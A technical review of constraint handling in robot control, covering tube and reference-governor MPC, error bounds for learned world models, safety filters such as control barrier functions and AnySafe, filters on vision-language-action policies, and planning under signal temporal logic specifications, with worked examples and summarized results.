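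*Model Predictive Control for Tracking Bounded References With Arbitrary Dynamics* (Han, Hou and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to targets that keep moving. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) adapts it to small industrial computers.

*Reference governors* are an older solution for controllers that engineers don't want to replace. A governor sits between the operator and the controller and passes on only part of a requested change:

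$$r_t=r_{t-1}+\kappa\,(y_r-r_{t-1}).$$

At each step, it uses the largest κ between 0 and 1 for which the predicted response stays within the limits. If the previous reference was safe to hold, κ = 0 is always valid.

### Limits in planners that sample

CEM and MPPI cannot directly impose a limit on states. They can penalize or reject plans that break it, but rejection wastes more samples as plans get longer. If a random plan has an 80% chance of staying within the limit at each step, about 11% of ten-step plans stay within it throughout, but only 0.12% of thirty-step plans do. Out of 512 samples, that leaves an average of about 55 ten-step plans, but fewer than one thirty-step plan.

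Yin and colleagues reduce this waste by checking the samples at every simulated step. When a sample breaks the limit, they replace its state with that of a sample that is still safe and continue from there. On the racing car, 40 samples with this replacement gave the same collision rate as 190 without it.

When every sampled plan fails, there may be no valid plan, or the planner may have drawn too few samples. The optimizer in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) helps distinguish these cases. It starts from a sampled plan, makes linear approximations of the dynamics and limits around it, solves the simplified problem with slack variables that allow violations, and repeats. If it converges and still needs slack, there is probably no valid plan close to the current one, though one could exist elsewhere, such as on the other side of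 an obstacle.

### Bounding the errors of a learned model

The tube calculation needs a bound on *w*. With a learned model, *w* includes the model's own prediction errors, and nobody knows how large they can get. Recorded data can show that a proposed bound is too small, but not that it is large enough.

*Gaussian process regression* is a common way to estimate the error. It fits a function to data and gives a prediction μ and a standard deviation σ, which grows with distance from the data. The planner assumes that the true error lies within βσ of μ. *A robust and adaptive MPC formulation for Gaussian process models* (2025) proves recursive feasibility and constraint satisfaction for a planner whose tubes contain the true trajectory.

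Choosing β is the weak point. Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control*, note that rigorous values depend on quantities that are usually unknown, so engineers typically choose β by rule of thumb. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, examined the same bounds in algorithms that tune controllers. A valid β requires an upper limit on a certain norm of the unknown function (loosely, how large and rough the function is). They conclude that engineers cannot currently derive this limit from what they typically know about a system. Every implementation they knew of used a heuristic instead, usually β = 2, which voids the theoretical guarantee. In their numerical experiments, invalid bounds led to safety violations. A very high guess doesn't solve the problem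 either, because according to *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), the uncertainty can become so large that the algorithm finds nothing else safe to try.

Fiedler and colleagues propose relying on limits on the noise and on how fast the function can change. These are also assumptions, but an engineer can sometimes justify them from physics. Disagreement within an ensemble of models offers less assurance because it is not a bound.

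*Conformal prediction* avoids assumptions about the shape of the function. An engineer measures the model's errors on data kept out of training and sorts them. With 199 errors, the next error has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the 190th smallest, which serves as the bound. Long plans need more data. To keep the total risk at 5% over ten steps, the engineer can allow 0.5% per step, which means using the largest of the 199 errors as the bound. For twenty steps, 199 errors are too few to give any finite bound. *End-to-End Differentiable Predictive Control with Probabilistic Constraint-Satisfaction Guarantees for Building Demand Response* (2026) calibrates a separate margin for each prediction step, using the errors that build up over multi-step predictions.

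The guarantee requires the new errors to be *exchangeable* with the old ones, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their statistics. A new goal or limit can easily break this condition by sending the robot to places where the model is worse. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) covers new planning problems only if they come from the same distribution as the calibration problems. Nobody can confirm this in advance for a limit a user has just invented.

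Two papers offer partial remedies. *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (2026) updates the bound while the robot operates, but the bound grows only after the robot makes larger errors. *Safety Beyond the Training Data* (2026) gives some calibration errors more weight than others. Its guarantee weakens the more the error distributions differ, and the planner can't measure that difference exactly for states it hasn't visited.

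### Violation rates in learned world models

Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, tested how much these margins help when a planner works from camera images. They trained world models for three simulated tasks, then added a constraint to each task. An arm had to keep one joint within a narrow range, a gripper had to carry a cube without rising above 9 cm, and two arms had to move a rope around an obstacle. The full method bounds the model's errors with conformal prediction and builds tubes from those bounds. The table shows the share of trials without a violation, out of about 35 per task.

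| Planner | Joint range | Gripper height | Rope and obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0% | 0% | 54% |
| Limit, no tubes | 100% | 25–31% | 69–78% |
| Limit with tubes | 100% | 94% | 100% |

The ranges cover two versions of the planner, one of which also had to stay near familiar states. For the gripper, adding the limit to the optimization achieved less than half of the possible improvement, and allowing for model error achieved most of the rest. The tubes increased the time for each gripper decision only from 0.35 to 0.36 seconds. However, finding no violations in only 35 trials is still compatible with a true violation rate of about 8%.

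The planner could not measure height or distance directly, so to add each limit, Nath and colleagues trained a classifier on images labelled as safe or unsafe. They did not change the world model. Their guarantee assumes exchangeable errors and relies on a linear approximation of how errors spread around the plan.

Younger's results are less encouraging. His simulated robot had to reach a series of goals without entering hazards, and he trained its world model only on recorded data. In the main comparison, his optimizer broke a limit in 21% of episodes, compared with 25% for MPPI and CEM given the same computing time. The difference was not statistically significant, and it almost disappeared when he included all six models.

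The safety margin had a much larger effect. On the easier task, widening it from zero to 0.5 metres cut violations from 57% to 7%, although the robot earned much less reward. On the harder task, which had more obstacles, a margin of 0.1 or 0.2 metres cut violations from 37% to 13%, but 0.5 metres raised them to 43%. With a margin that wide, the optimizer found no valid plan nearby at 26% of steps.

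Between 93% and 98% of violations came after a plan that already failed the safety condition in the model's predictions. The robot carried out these plans anyway because Younger had not given it a fallback. If the robot could still have stopped or turned away at that point, a simple backup controller might have prevented more violations than a better optimizer.

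## How do safety filters enforce constraints on any controller?

A safety filter, which Younger's robot lacked, sits between a controller and the motors. It checks whether the robot could still stay safe after each action the controller proposes, and substitutes another action if it could not. The controller can be a planner, a trained policy or a person with a joystick. A user can add a new limit to a trained policy without changing its weights, which weakens the case for replanning a whole task just to add a constraint.

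*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) divides every filter into three parts. The *fallback policy* is a known way of staying safe, such as braking. The *monitor* checks whether the fallback would still work after the proposed action, and the *intervention scheme* changes the action if it would not. As with recursive feasibility, a fallback that works at the start will then work at every later step, whatever the controller proposes. The robot does not have to use the fallback, only keep it available.

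### Three filters for one car

*Data-Driven Safety Filters* (Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes the three main designs. The car from the earlier example travels at 10 m/s towards a no-go line and can stop in time if *d* ≥ *v*²/10. It now makes a decision every 0.1 seconds, and its policy doesn't account for the line and commands the same speed.

A *predictive safety filter* looks for the action nearest the proposed one from which a safe backup plan exists:

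$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\lVert u_0-u_{\text{prop}}\rVert\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_0=s,\;\; x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k),\;\; h(x_k,u_k)\ge 0,\;\; x_N\in S.$$

This is the MPC problem with the task cost replaced by the distance from the proposed action $u_{\text{prop}}$, and *S* is the terminal safe set. The filter carries out only $u_0$. The rest of the plan shows that the system can still reach *S* without violating the constraints. At 12 metres from the line, holding speed for one step leaves 11 metres, and the car needs 10 to stop, so the filter changes nothing. At 10.5 metres, holding speed would leave only 9.5, so the filter brakes at about 2.5 m/s², the gentlest braking that still lets the car stop in time.

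A *control barrier function* *b*(*x*) is positive inside a safe set and zero on its edge. The filter restricts how fast it may fall:

$$\min_{u}\lVert u-u_{\text{prop}}\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot b(x,u)\ge-\alpha\,b(x).$$

Far from the edge *b* may fall quickly, and at the edge it may not fall at all. For the car, *b* = *d* − *v*²/10 works. If *a* is the acceleration, *b* changes at the rate −*v*(1 + *a*/5), so the condition becomes

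$$a\le 5\left(\frac{\alpha b}{v}-1\right).$$

With α = 2 per second, the filter starts braking 15 metres from the line. It requires 3 m/s² of braking at 12 metres and 4.5 m/s² at 10.5 metres. The filter runs very fast because it doesn't search over future actions, but an engineer has to find a suitable *b* first. The distance *d* would not work as *b*, because its rate of change depends on the current speed, so the condition would not restrict *a*.

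*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* computes the states from which failure can't be avoided. Let *m*(*x*) be the safety margin, here the distance to the line, which becomes negative once the car has crossed it. The safety value function satisfies

$$V(x)=\min\Big\{m(x),\;\max_u V\big(f(x,u)\big)\Big\}.$$

*V*(*x*) is the smallest margin the car will ever have if it acts as safely as possible from now on. For this car, *V* = *d* − *v*²/10. At 8 metres *V* is −2, matching the 2-metre overshoot that no filter can prevent. The simplest filter that uses *V* lets an action through if *V* is at least zero in the next state. Otherwise it applies the safest action, which is full braking. To account for disturbances, an engineer can have the filter check the lowest *V* that any disturbance considered possible could produce in the next state.

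The table shows how hard each filter would brake, in m/s², if the car arrived at each distance at 10 m/s.

| Distance to the line | Predictive filter | Control barrier function | Hamilton-Jacobi switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 m | 0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 10.5 m | 2.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| 10 m | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Switching to full braking leaves the policy's actions unchanged for as long as possible, but it can make the motion jerky. If the policy keeps pushing towards the limit, control can switch back and forth between the policy and the fallback. As with terminal sets, computing *V* numerically is practical only for a few state variables. Hsu and colleagues put the maximum at about six, where a grid with 100 points per variable needs a trillion points.

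Wabersich and colleagues tried all three designs on an upright pendulum, with a controller that pushed it towards its limits at full torque for six seconds. The Hamilton-Jacobi filter needed about a minute of computation beforehand and allowed a wide range of motion. The barrier function gave smoother control but allowed less motion. A predictive filter with a 20-step horizon altered the controller's commands least but needed far more computation during use, while one with a 2-step horizon altered them most. None came close to an ideal filter given all the controller's future commands, which intervened for less than two seconds at the start and then left the controller alone. Real filters rarely have this information, so they correct each command as it comes.

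### Learned safety values and AnySafe

When a limit changes, the user of a predictive filter edits *h* and, if necessary, the terminal set *S*, much as with a planner. For the other two designs, the work depends on what the function takes as input. The car's *V* works for a line anywhere on the road because it takes the distance to the line as input. To forbid the left lane instead, an engineer has to compute a new function.

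A *latent safety filter* learns *V* as a neural network on the latent states of a world model. It can then handle failures that are hard to write as formulas, such as spilling the contents of a bag. Training moves *V*(*z*) towards

$$(1-\gamma)\,m(z)+\gamma\min\Big\{m(z),\;\max_a V(z')\Big\},$$

where *z*′ is the predicted next latent state. The margin *m* usually comes from a classifier trained on labelled failures. Because *m* enters every training target, the finished network encodes one particular constraint, and editing *m* afterwards leaves *V* as it was.

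Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *AnySafe*, make the constraint an input. The user supplies an image of the outcome to avoid, and the filter adapts to it without retraining. They build the filter as follows:

1. They train a world model on recorded images and actions.
2. They train a small network to measure similarity between latent states. It learns from labelled images that two states are similar when, for example, the objects on a table are in nearly the same place. The safety margin shrinks as the current state becomes more similar to the forbidden image.
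3. They train *V* and a fallback policy on trajectories that the world model imagines, each time drawing a random recorded image as the outcome to avoid.
4. They use conformal prediction on held-out images to decide how similar a state must be to count as a failure.

A simulated car moved at constant speed and could only steer. The filter had to keep it at least half a metre from the position shown in an image. The fallback policy started from 250 states in which staying safe was possible and kept the car safe in 92.4% of rollouts, compared with 90.8% for a filter trained and tested on a single region in the centre. That gap is only four rollouts, so the evidence shows neither a loss nor a real gain in safety from making the filter adaptable. Without the learned similarity measure, the figure dropped to 83.6%. A similar filter given the car's true position and heading reached 98.8%, which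 suggests that working from images caused most of the remaining failures.

The user can also change the size of the forbidden region. Recalibrating the same filter for a radius of 0.3 metres instead of 0.5 reduced the car's average closest approach from 0.57 to 0.38 metres. The conformal guarantee covers only the similarity measure, ensuring that the filter will recognize at least 99.5% of truly similar pairs of images. It does not cover errors in *V* or the fallback policy. In this test the fallback failed in 7.6% of rollouts that it could have kept safe.

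On a real Franka robot arm, a person swept small objects across a table with a brush while the filter kept the objects out of a region shown in an image. Agrawal and colleagues recorded 30 sweeps towards forbidden regions and replayed them through the filter. Fewer than 2% of the measured distances fell below the limit. For comparison, they trained three fixed filters, each for one region. For a new region between two of these, *AnySafe* detected the danger, while all three fixed filters missed it.

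The method depends on the forbidden image resembling something in the world model's training data. If that data contains no broken cups, a photograph of one may not produce a useful limit. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) uses a written constraint instead of an image. Its filter reduced violations in simulated pick-and-place, wiping and stacking tasks, and partly transferred to new constraints of the kinds it was trained on.

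### Caution, deadlock and conflicting filters

Safety alone is a poor measure of a filter, because a robot that never moves will never drive into anything. Hsu and colleagues recall early self-driving prototypes that took the off-ramp because they could not find a safe gap in motorway traffic. A weak fallback makes a filter more cautious, because the filter has to intervene while the fallback can still keep the robot safe. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares this kind of caution across designs by looking at the set of states in which each one leaves the controller alone.

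Learned filters can be overcautious for other reasons. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), a latent filter kept a robot from spilling a bag's contents but also from lifting the bag. The paper identifies two problems with learning a barrier function this way. First, a classifier that separates failure from success gives little indication of how close a failure is, so the learned value may barely change until just before a failure. Second, the value function learns mostly from a cautious safety policy, so it can misjudge the actions of a bolder task policy.

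Even an accurate filter can leave a robot stuck. Suppose a policy drives the household robot straight to the door and a filter forbids the rug in its path. When the robot reaches the edge of the rug, the nearest safe action is to stop. The policy then receives the same observation and outputs the same action, so the robot may stand there indefinitely. A planner with the same limit would go around the rug. Giving a predictive filter a longer horizon doesn't solve this, because its objective is to stay close to the policy's action, not to reach the door. Replanning the task is most useful when a new limit blocks the policy's usual route.

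In *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters*, Milios, Wabersich and colleagues (2024) also require the system to converge towards a reference, such as a path for a car to follow. This can rule out some unproductive behaviour, but someone still has to supply a reference that goes around the rug.

Two filters can also conflict. Suppose a second filter protects the car from a truck close behind by limiting its braking to 3 m/s². At 10.5 metres from the line, the barrier function requires 4.5 m/s², so no action satisfies both filters. If the filters run in series, the second will override the first. Even at 12 metres, where the car is safe under each filter alone, it can't stop in time under both, because braking at 3 m/s² takes 16.7 metres. States that are safe under each limit separately may therefore be unsafe under both. An engineer has to compute one safe set for the combined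 limits or put both into a single predictive filter.

### Filters on general-purpose robot policies

*Vision-language-action* (VLA) models are policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Tabbara and colleagues found that safety rules written into the instruction can have little effect on these movements. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead adds a filter called AEGIS, which corrects the policy's output before the robot moves. A vision-language model identifies the most dangerous obstacle, an object detector and depth cameras locate it, and the software fits an ellipsoid around it. A second ellipsoid surrounds the robot's gripper, and a barrier function based on the distance between the two ellipsoids limits each movement. The correction takes 0.36 milliseconds and requires no retraining.

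AEGIS was tested on a VLA policy called π0.5 in 1,600 simulated episodes. When the robot could move and rotate its gripper, AEGIS raised the share of episodes without a collision from 17.1% to 68.9%. Task success also rose, from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because the robot no longer knocked over obstacles that then got in its way. But on the longest tasks, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%.

Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper cannot hit the obstacle if their ellipsoids fully enclose them. Even so, 31% of episodes had a collision, mainly because of errors in identifying or locating the obstacle. The filter also does not protect the rest of the arm. Some robots avoided the obstacle but then failed the task because the detour had taken them to positions rare in the policy's training data.

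*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) applies constraints while the policy generates its actions. Averaged over the eight object-handling scenarios in the same benchmark, this method avoided collisions in 84% of episodes and succeeded in 86%, compared with 75% and 80% for AEGIS. But the AEGIS averages match those Hu and colleagues reported for episodes that ended after 300 steps, while the newer method took 306 steps on average and 484 in one scenario. It evidently had more time, so the success rates are not directly comparable.

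The strongest evidence about lost performance comes from real robots. In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) placed an obstacle directly in the way of two tasks, putting a sponge in a basket and closing a drawer. They tested π0.5 and another VLA policy, GR00T N1.5, with and without the same kind of barrier filter. The robot hit the obstacle in every run without the filter and in none with it. The table shows how often the robot completed the task, whether or not it collided, in 20 runs per entry.

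| Training demonstrations | Filter | π0.5, sponge | π0.5, drawer | GR00T, sponge | GR00T, drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct paths | Off | 30% | 45% | 35% | 70% |
| Direct paths | On | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Varied paths, nothing in the way | On | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Paths around obstacles | On | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% |

The filter made π0.5 safe but almost useless until the researchers retrained the model on more varied demonstrations. All versions used the same number of demonstrations, so the improvement came from the variety. The demonstrations with varied paths gave the robot practice at finishing the task from unusual positions, which helped when the filter pushed it off its usual path. They also helped with obstacles of unfamiliar types and sizes, although they didn't show the robot avoiding anything. A user could therefore retrain a policy once to cope with interventions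 and still change the exact limits later through the filter.

### Filtering or safety fine-tuning

Fine-tuning for safety changes the policy itself. SafeVLA, for example, adds safety constraints to a VLA policy's reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues and Huang, Chang and colleagues both discuss SafeVLA and argue that such training gives no hard guarantee in unfamiliar situations. Hu and colleagues add that it needs a lot of computation and safe robot data. Neither group compares its filter with SafeVLA experimentally, so their studies don't show which approach better balances safety and task success.

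Huang, Chang and colleagues tested whether their retrained π0.5 could avoid collisions on the sponge task without the filter. With familiar obstacles, it avoided collisions in 80% of runs after training on varied paths and in 65% after training on paths around obstacles. With unfamiliar obstacles, those rates fell to 50% and 35%. With the filter on, it avoided collisions in every run under all four conditions. They used imitation learning rather than SafeVLA's reinforcement learning, but the results show that obstacle avoidance learned from demonstrations may not carry over reliably to new obstacles.

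Fine-tuning can teach a policy a new route around a hazard, which a filter cannot do, but a new kind of limit may require another round of training. AEGIS can fit an ellipsoid to a new obstacle without any training, but it only keeps the gripper away from obstacles. To enforce another kind of rule, such as "keep the cup upright", someone would have to add a suitable barrier function.

### Controllers that know about their filter

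In theory, filtering need not reduce performance. Hsu and colleagues show that with a perfect filter, the best policy for the filtered robot does as well as the best policy that obeys the limits by itself, so engineers can design the filter without knowing the task. But this result only covers policies optimized with the filter in place. When a limit changes at test time, the policy has usually been trained before the filter was added.

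One remedy is to account for the filter when training the controller. Hsu and colleagues describe work that added the safety value to a policy's reward, which reduced interventions and helped learning. Another is to slow the robot along its original path instead of pushing it aside. This keeps the robot in positions like those the policy was trained on, but as Huang, Chang and colleagues point out, it doesn't help when the path is blocked.

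A planner can account for a new filter without retraining. It passes each simulated action through the filter before predicting the next state, so a plan that would stall at the edge of the rug scores badly and the planner searches for another route. In a driving experiment that Hsu and colleagues describe, a planner designed around its Hamilton-Jacobi filter responded with a gentle swerve when a radio-controlled car encroached.

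## How can rules about time and order be given to a planner?

A planner that adds up a penalty for each step can't enforce a rule about order, such as "visit the kitchen before the dock", for the same reason that a task vector can't express one. It also can't limit the length of a stay. If each second in a zone adds one point, six separate one-second visits get the same total as one six-second stay, though only the long stay breaks a five-second limit. To enforce these rules, the planner has to score the trajectory as a whole.

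### Signal temporal logic

*Signal temporal logic* (STL) is a formal language for such rules. Its smallest parts are *predicates*, conditions on the state at one moment. Each has the form μ(*x*) ≥ 0. For "at least 0.5 metres from the obstacle", μ is the distance to the obstacle minus 0.5. "And", "or" and "not" combine predicates, and three operators place them in time:

- *Always*, $G_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$, requires φ to hold at every moment from *a* to *b* seconds from now.
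- *Eventually*, $F_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$, requires φ to hold at some moment in that window.
- *Until*, $\varphi_1\,U_{[a,b]}\,\varphi_2$, requires φ₂ to hold at some moment in the window and φ₁ to hold at every moment before it.

| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Visit A before B | $(\neg B)\;U\;A$ |
| Recharge within ten minutes | $F_{[0,600]}\;\text{charging}$ |
| Never stay in the zone for more than five seconds | $G\,F_{[0,5]}\,\neg\text{zone}$ |

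The last formula requires that, at every moment, the robot is outside the zone at some point in the next five seconds.

An older language, *linear temporal logic* (LTL), has the same operators but no clock times, and its basic conditions are either true or false. It can express "A before B" but cannot directly express "within ten minutes".

### Scoring a trajectory

A yes-or-no answer gives a planner little to work with, because it doesn't distinguish a near miss from a hopeless plan. STL therefore also has a numerical score called *robustness*, ρ, which is positive when the trajectory satisfies the formula and negative when it breaks it. For a predicate, robustness is the value of μ. The other rules are

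$$\rho^{\varphi_1\wedge\varphi_2}=\min(\rho^{\varphi_1},\rho^{\varphi_2}),\qquad \rho^{\varphi_1\vee\varphi_2}=\max(\rho^{\varphi_1},\rho^{\varphi_2}),$$

$$\rho^{G_{[a,b]}\varphi}(t)=\min_{t'\in[t+a,\,t+b]}\rho^{\varphi}(t'),\qquad \rho^{F_{[a,b]}\varphi}(t)=\max_{t'\in[t+a,\,t+b]}\rho^{\varphi}(t').$$

"Always" is only as good as its worst moment, and "eventually" is as good as its best.

Suppose a robot must always stay at least 0.5 metres from an obstacle and eventually come within 0.3 metres of its dock. The robot drives in a straight line, one metre per step. The obstacle is 0.8 metres to the side of the halfway point, and the dock is 4.1 metres from the start.

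| Step | Distance to obstacle | Minus 0.5 | Distance to dock | 0.3 minus distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.15 | 1.65 | 4.10 | −3.80 |
| 1 | 1.28 | 0.78 | 3.10 | −2.80 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 2.10 | −1.80 |
| 3 | 1.28 | 0.78 | 1.10 | −0.80 |
| 4 | 2.15 | 1.65 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The smallest number in the third column is 0.30, so "always" scores 0.30. The largest in the last column is 0.20, so "eventually" scores 0.20. The whole rule scores the lower of the two, 0.20. Passing farther from the obstacle wouldn't raise this score, because docking has the lower score.

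Units matter for the same reason. If someone adds a battery condition measured in percent, a 5% margin counts as 5 and will almost never be the minimum, while a 5-centimetre margin counts as 0.05 if distance is measured in metres. Whoever writes the rule has to scale its predicates so that their margins are comparable.

A planner can require ρ to be positive, maximize ρ, or do both. The search is the hard part because the minimum and maximum make ρ depend on one moment at a time.

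### Three ways to search

Raman, Donzé and colleagues (2014), in *Model Predictive Control with Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, turned the formula into constraints in a *mixed-integer program*, an optimization problem in which some variables can take only whole-number values. Each predicate gets a variable $z_t$ for each step, which is 1 if the predicate holds and 0 if it doesn't. Two constraints tie it to the state:

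$$\mu(x_t)\le M z_t-\epsilon,\qquad -\mu(x_t)\le M(1-z_t)-\epsilon,$$

where *M* is a very large number and ε a very small one. If $z_t=1$, the second constraint forces μ to be positive. If $z_t=0$, the first forces it to be negative. "Always" then requires every $z_t$ in the window to be 1, and "eventually" requires at least one. With linear dynamics and a linear cost, a solver that runs to completion either finds the best plan or shows that none exists.

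The predicates have to be linear, so the round obstacle must be replaced with a polygon, such as a square. Staying out of a square means being to the left of it, to the right, in front, or behind, which takes four predicates. With four more for a square dock and a horizon of 30 steps, the problem has about 240 binary variables, and each further obstacle adds 120. In the worst case, the solving time grows exponentially with the number of binary variables. Rules that use only "always" and "and" are much faster to solve because they need no binary variables. Keeping a robot inside a rectangular room is therefore much easier than keeping it out of a rectangular zone.

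A formula's structure can affect solving time more than its length does. *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Raman, Donzé and colleagues, 2017) timed two encodings on four short formulas over 30 steps, with dynamics so simple that only the formula made the problem difficult. The second encoding also computes robustness, which needs binary variables for each operator. Three formulas took under 0.14 seconds to solve with either encoding. The fourth, which required one signal to exceed a threshold and two others to do so shortly afterwards, took 0.22 seconds with the basic encoding and 239 seconds with the robustness encoding. However, when no plan satisfies the rule, the robustness encoding lets the planner accept a slightly negative robustness instead of returning nothing. Later work has reduced the number of binary variables (*Mixed-Integer Programming for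 Signal Temporal Logic with Fewer Binary Variables*, 2022) or tried to do without them (*Integer-Free Control Synthesis for Signal Temporal Logic via Ranked Implicants*, 2026).

A second approach replaces the minimum and maximum with smooth functions so that the planner can follow gradients. A common choice for the minimum is

$$\widetilde{\min}(r_1,\dots,r_n)=-\frac1k\ln\sum_i e^{-k r_i}.$$

For the robot's two scores, 0.30 and 0.20, this gives −0.44 at *k* = 1, 0.17 at *k* = 10 and 0.20 at *k* = 100. A small *k* makes a valid plan look like a violation. A large *k* is accurate, but nearly all of the gradient comes from the worst moment, so the search gets little guidance about the rest of the trajectory. *Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) uses a different smooth score, cumulative robustness, and increases it by gradient ascent inside MPC.

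Smoothing avoids binary variables, but the planner can still get stuck in a local optimum. If the rule is "reach dock A or dock B", the gradient tends to pull the plan towards whichever dock the first guess came closer to, even if a wall blocks the way. The planner can restart from several guesses, but a failed search doesn't prove that the rule is impossible to satisfy.

Sampling planners such as MPPI need neither linear predicates nor gradients, because they can simulate random plans and compute the robustness of each. But a sample has to run until the rule's last deadline before the planner can score it, so with a ten-second rule and 100 decisions per second, each sample is up to 1,000 steps long. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-aware Model Predictive Path Integral Control with Signal Temporal Logic*, found that this kind of planner needed 91 to 1,061 seconds of computation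 for ten-second missions. In the slowest case, that is about one second per decision, when a decision is due every hundredth of a second.

### Remembering what the robot has already done

Replanning can break rules about time and order if the planner evaluates them afresh from the current state. Suppose the rule is "visit the kitchen, then the dock", and the robot has just left the kitchen. When it replans, the kitchen visit no longer counts, so it turns back. A deadline such as "recharge within ten minutes" restarts at every step, so the robot can put off charging forever. Bansal and colleagues observed similar procrastination in goal-reaching controllers when the horizon was reset.

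Raman and colleagues solve this by keeping the past states in the optimization problem as fixed values, so the planner always evaluates the formula from its original start. A more compact method keeps only the *remaining formula*. *Sleep When Everything Looks Fine* (2023) defines this as what is left after the planner drops the parts the robot has already satisfied and shortens the time windows of those still running. If a part misses its deadline, the whole task has failed.

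For LTL, the record can be a finite automaton, a diagram whose states stand for stages of progress. The rule "visit A before B" needs three states: neither visited, rule satisfied, and rule broken. The planner needs no information about the past beyond the robot's position and the automaton's state.

What a planner records about the robot's past matters when a user adds a rule halfway through a mission. Suppose the new rule is "visit the pantry before the dock" and the robot was in the pantry a minute ago. The planner can check this if it stored the full trajectory, but if it stored only its progress on the old rule, it may send the robot to the pantry again. The user also has to decide whether visits made before the rule was added should count.

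### A promise that a short horizon can't keep

Even a planner with a perfect memory can miss a deadline beyond its horizon. Suppose a robot must reach its charger within 10 seconds. It starts 6 metres away, moves at up to 1 m/s, and has a cost function that rewards driving away from the charger. Its horizon is 3 seconds.

At first, no three-second plan can break the rule, because the deadline is still 10 seconds off. The robot therefore drives away at full speed. After 2 seconds it is 8 metres from the charger with 8 seconds left, so it must turn back then to arrive on time. But the deadline doesn't enter the three-second horizon until 7 seconds have passed. By then the robot is 13 metres away with 3 seconds left, and it ends up 10 metres short.

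Raman and colleagues avoid this by making the horizon at least as long as the formula's *bound*, the furthest into the future one might need to check to decide whether the formula holds. The time windows of nested operators add up, so "at every moment in the next 10 seconds, reach the charger within 6 seconds" has a bound of 16 seconds. But a longer horizon requires more binary variables or longer samples. *Robust Temporal Logic Model Predictive Control* (2015) adds that under uncertainty, planning for the worst case over a long horizon is usually too cautious and can leave no valid plan.

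The alternative is to work out in advance where the robot must be at each moment. Here it must be at most 10 − *t* metres from the charger after *t* seconds. A planner that enforces this limit at every step will turn back after 2 seconds, even with a very short horizon. *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications with Time Interval Decomposition* (2022) uses sets of this kind, containing the states from which the robot can still satisfy the rest of the formula. They play the same role as the terminal safe sets that give recursive feasibility. *Receding Horizon Temporal Logic Control for Finite Deterministic Systems* (2012) does something similar for LTL. It proves that if the formula can be satisfied from the starting state, the controller always has a valid plan and satisfies the formula. The proof assumes a finite number of states and no randomness.

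Zhao and colleagues build such shrinking regions into MPPI with a control barrier function that changes over time. In their simplest task, a simulated rover has 10 seconds to come within 0.5 metres of a target. The barrier function is positive inside a circle around the target, and the circle's radius shrinks from 3 metres to 0.5 metres over those 10 seconds. The planner penalizes samples that leave the circle too early, then corrects the chosen plan with a filter. The planner deletes each part of the barrier function once that part's deadline has passed.

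The table shows the share of 20 trials that satisfied the rule, with the average computation time for the whole mission.

| Planner | One target | Two targets | Two targets, goal elsewhere | 13 obstacles, one target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPPI with fixed penalties | 100%, 1.4 s | 100%, 3.3 s | 0%, 3.3 s | 0%, 6.0 s |
| MPPI scored by robustness | 100%, 190 s | 95%, 91 s | 90%, 91 s | 55%, 1,061 s |
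| MPPI with barrier function | 100%, 5.3 s | 100%, 8.8 s | 100%, 8.8 s | 100%, 18 s |

The second and third tasks have the same rule and differ only in the goal that the cost function sets for the rover, which is the centre of one of the targets in the second task and far from both in the third. Moving the goal took the ordinary planner from perfect to useless, presumably because the rover had satisfied the rule only by heading for its goal. Changing a planner's goal can therefore expose a timing rule that the planner was never enforcing.

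The 100% score in the first task covers only 19 of the 20 trials, because one ended early when no action satisfied the barrier. The planner uses a linear approximation of the barrier condition, so the proof that the exact condition satisfies the rule doesn't apply to it. Each new rule requires a new barrier function, and Zhao and colleagues constructed one for each task. Scoring samples by robustness is much slower, but a user can supply a new formula without any design work.

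### Learned planners on new formulas

A generative model can shift much of the search's computation to training. *TeLoGraF* (Meng and Fan, 2025) collected 200,000 STL formulas for five simulated robots, and trajectories that satisfy them. Its network takes a formula as a tree of operators and generates trajectories from random noise. At test time, it generates 1,024 trajectories per formula and keeps the one with the highest robustness. On a robot arm, the fast version was 124 times faster than a gradient-based planner and 61 times faster than CEM, and it satisfied more formulas than either.

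But the network generalizes unevenly. For a car-like robot, it satisfied 97% of the formulas it had trained on but 45% of new ones, even though the new formulas came from the same four templates. For the rest of the new formulas, none of the 1,024 trajectories was good enough. The planner can detect this before the robot moves by computing the robustness of its best trajectory, and could then pass the formula to a slower solver. Meng and Fan suggest refining the network's trajectories with classical methods.

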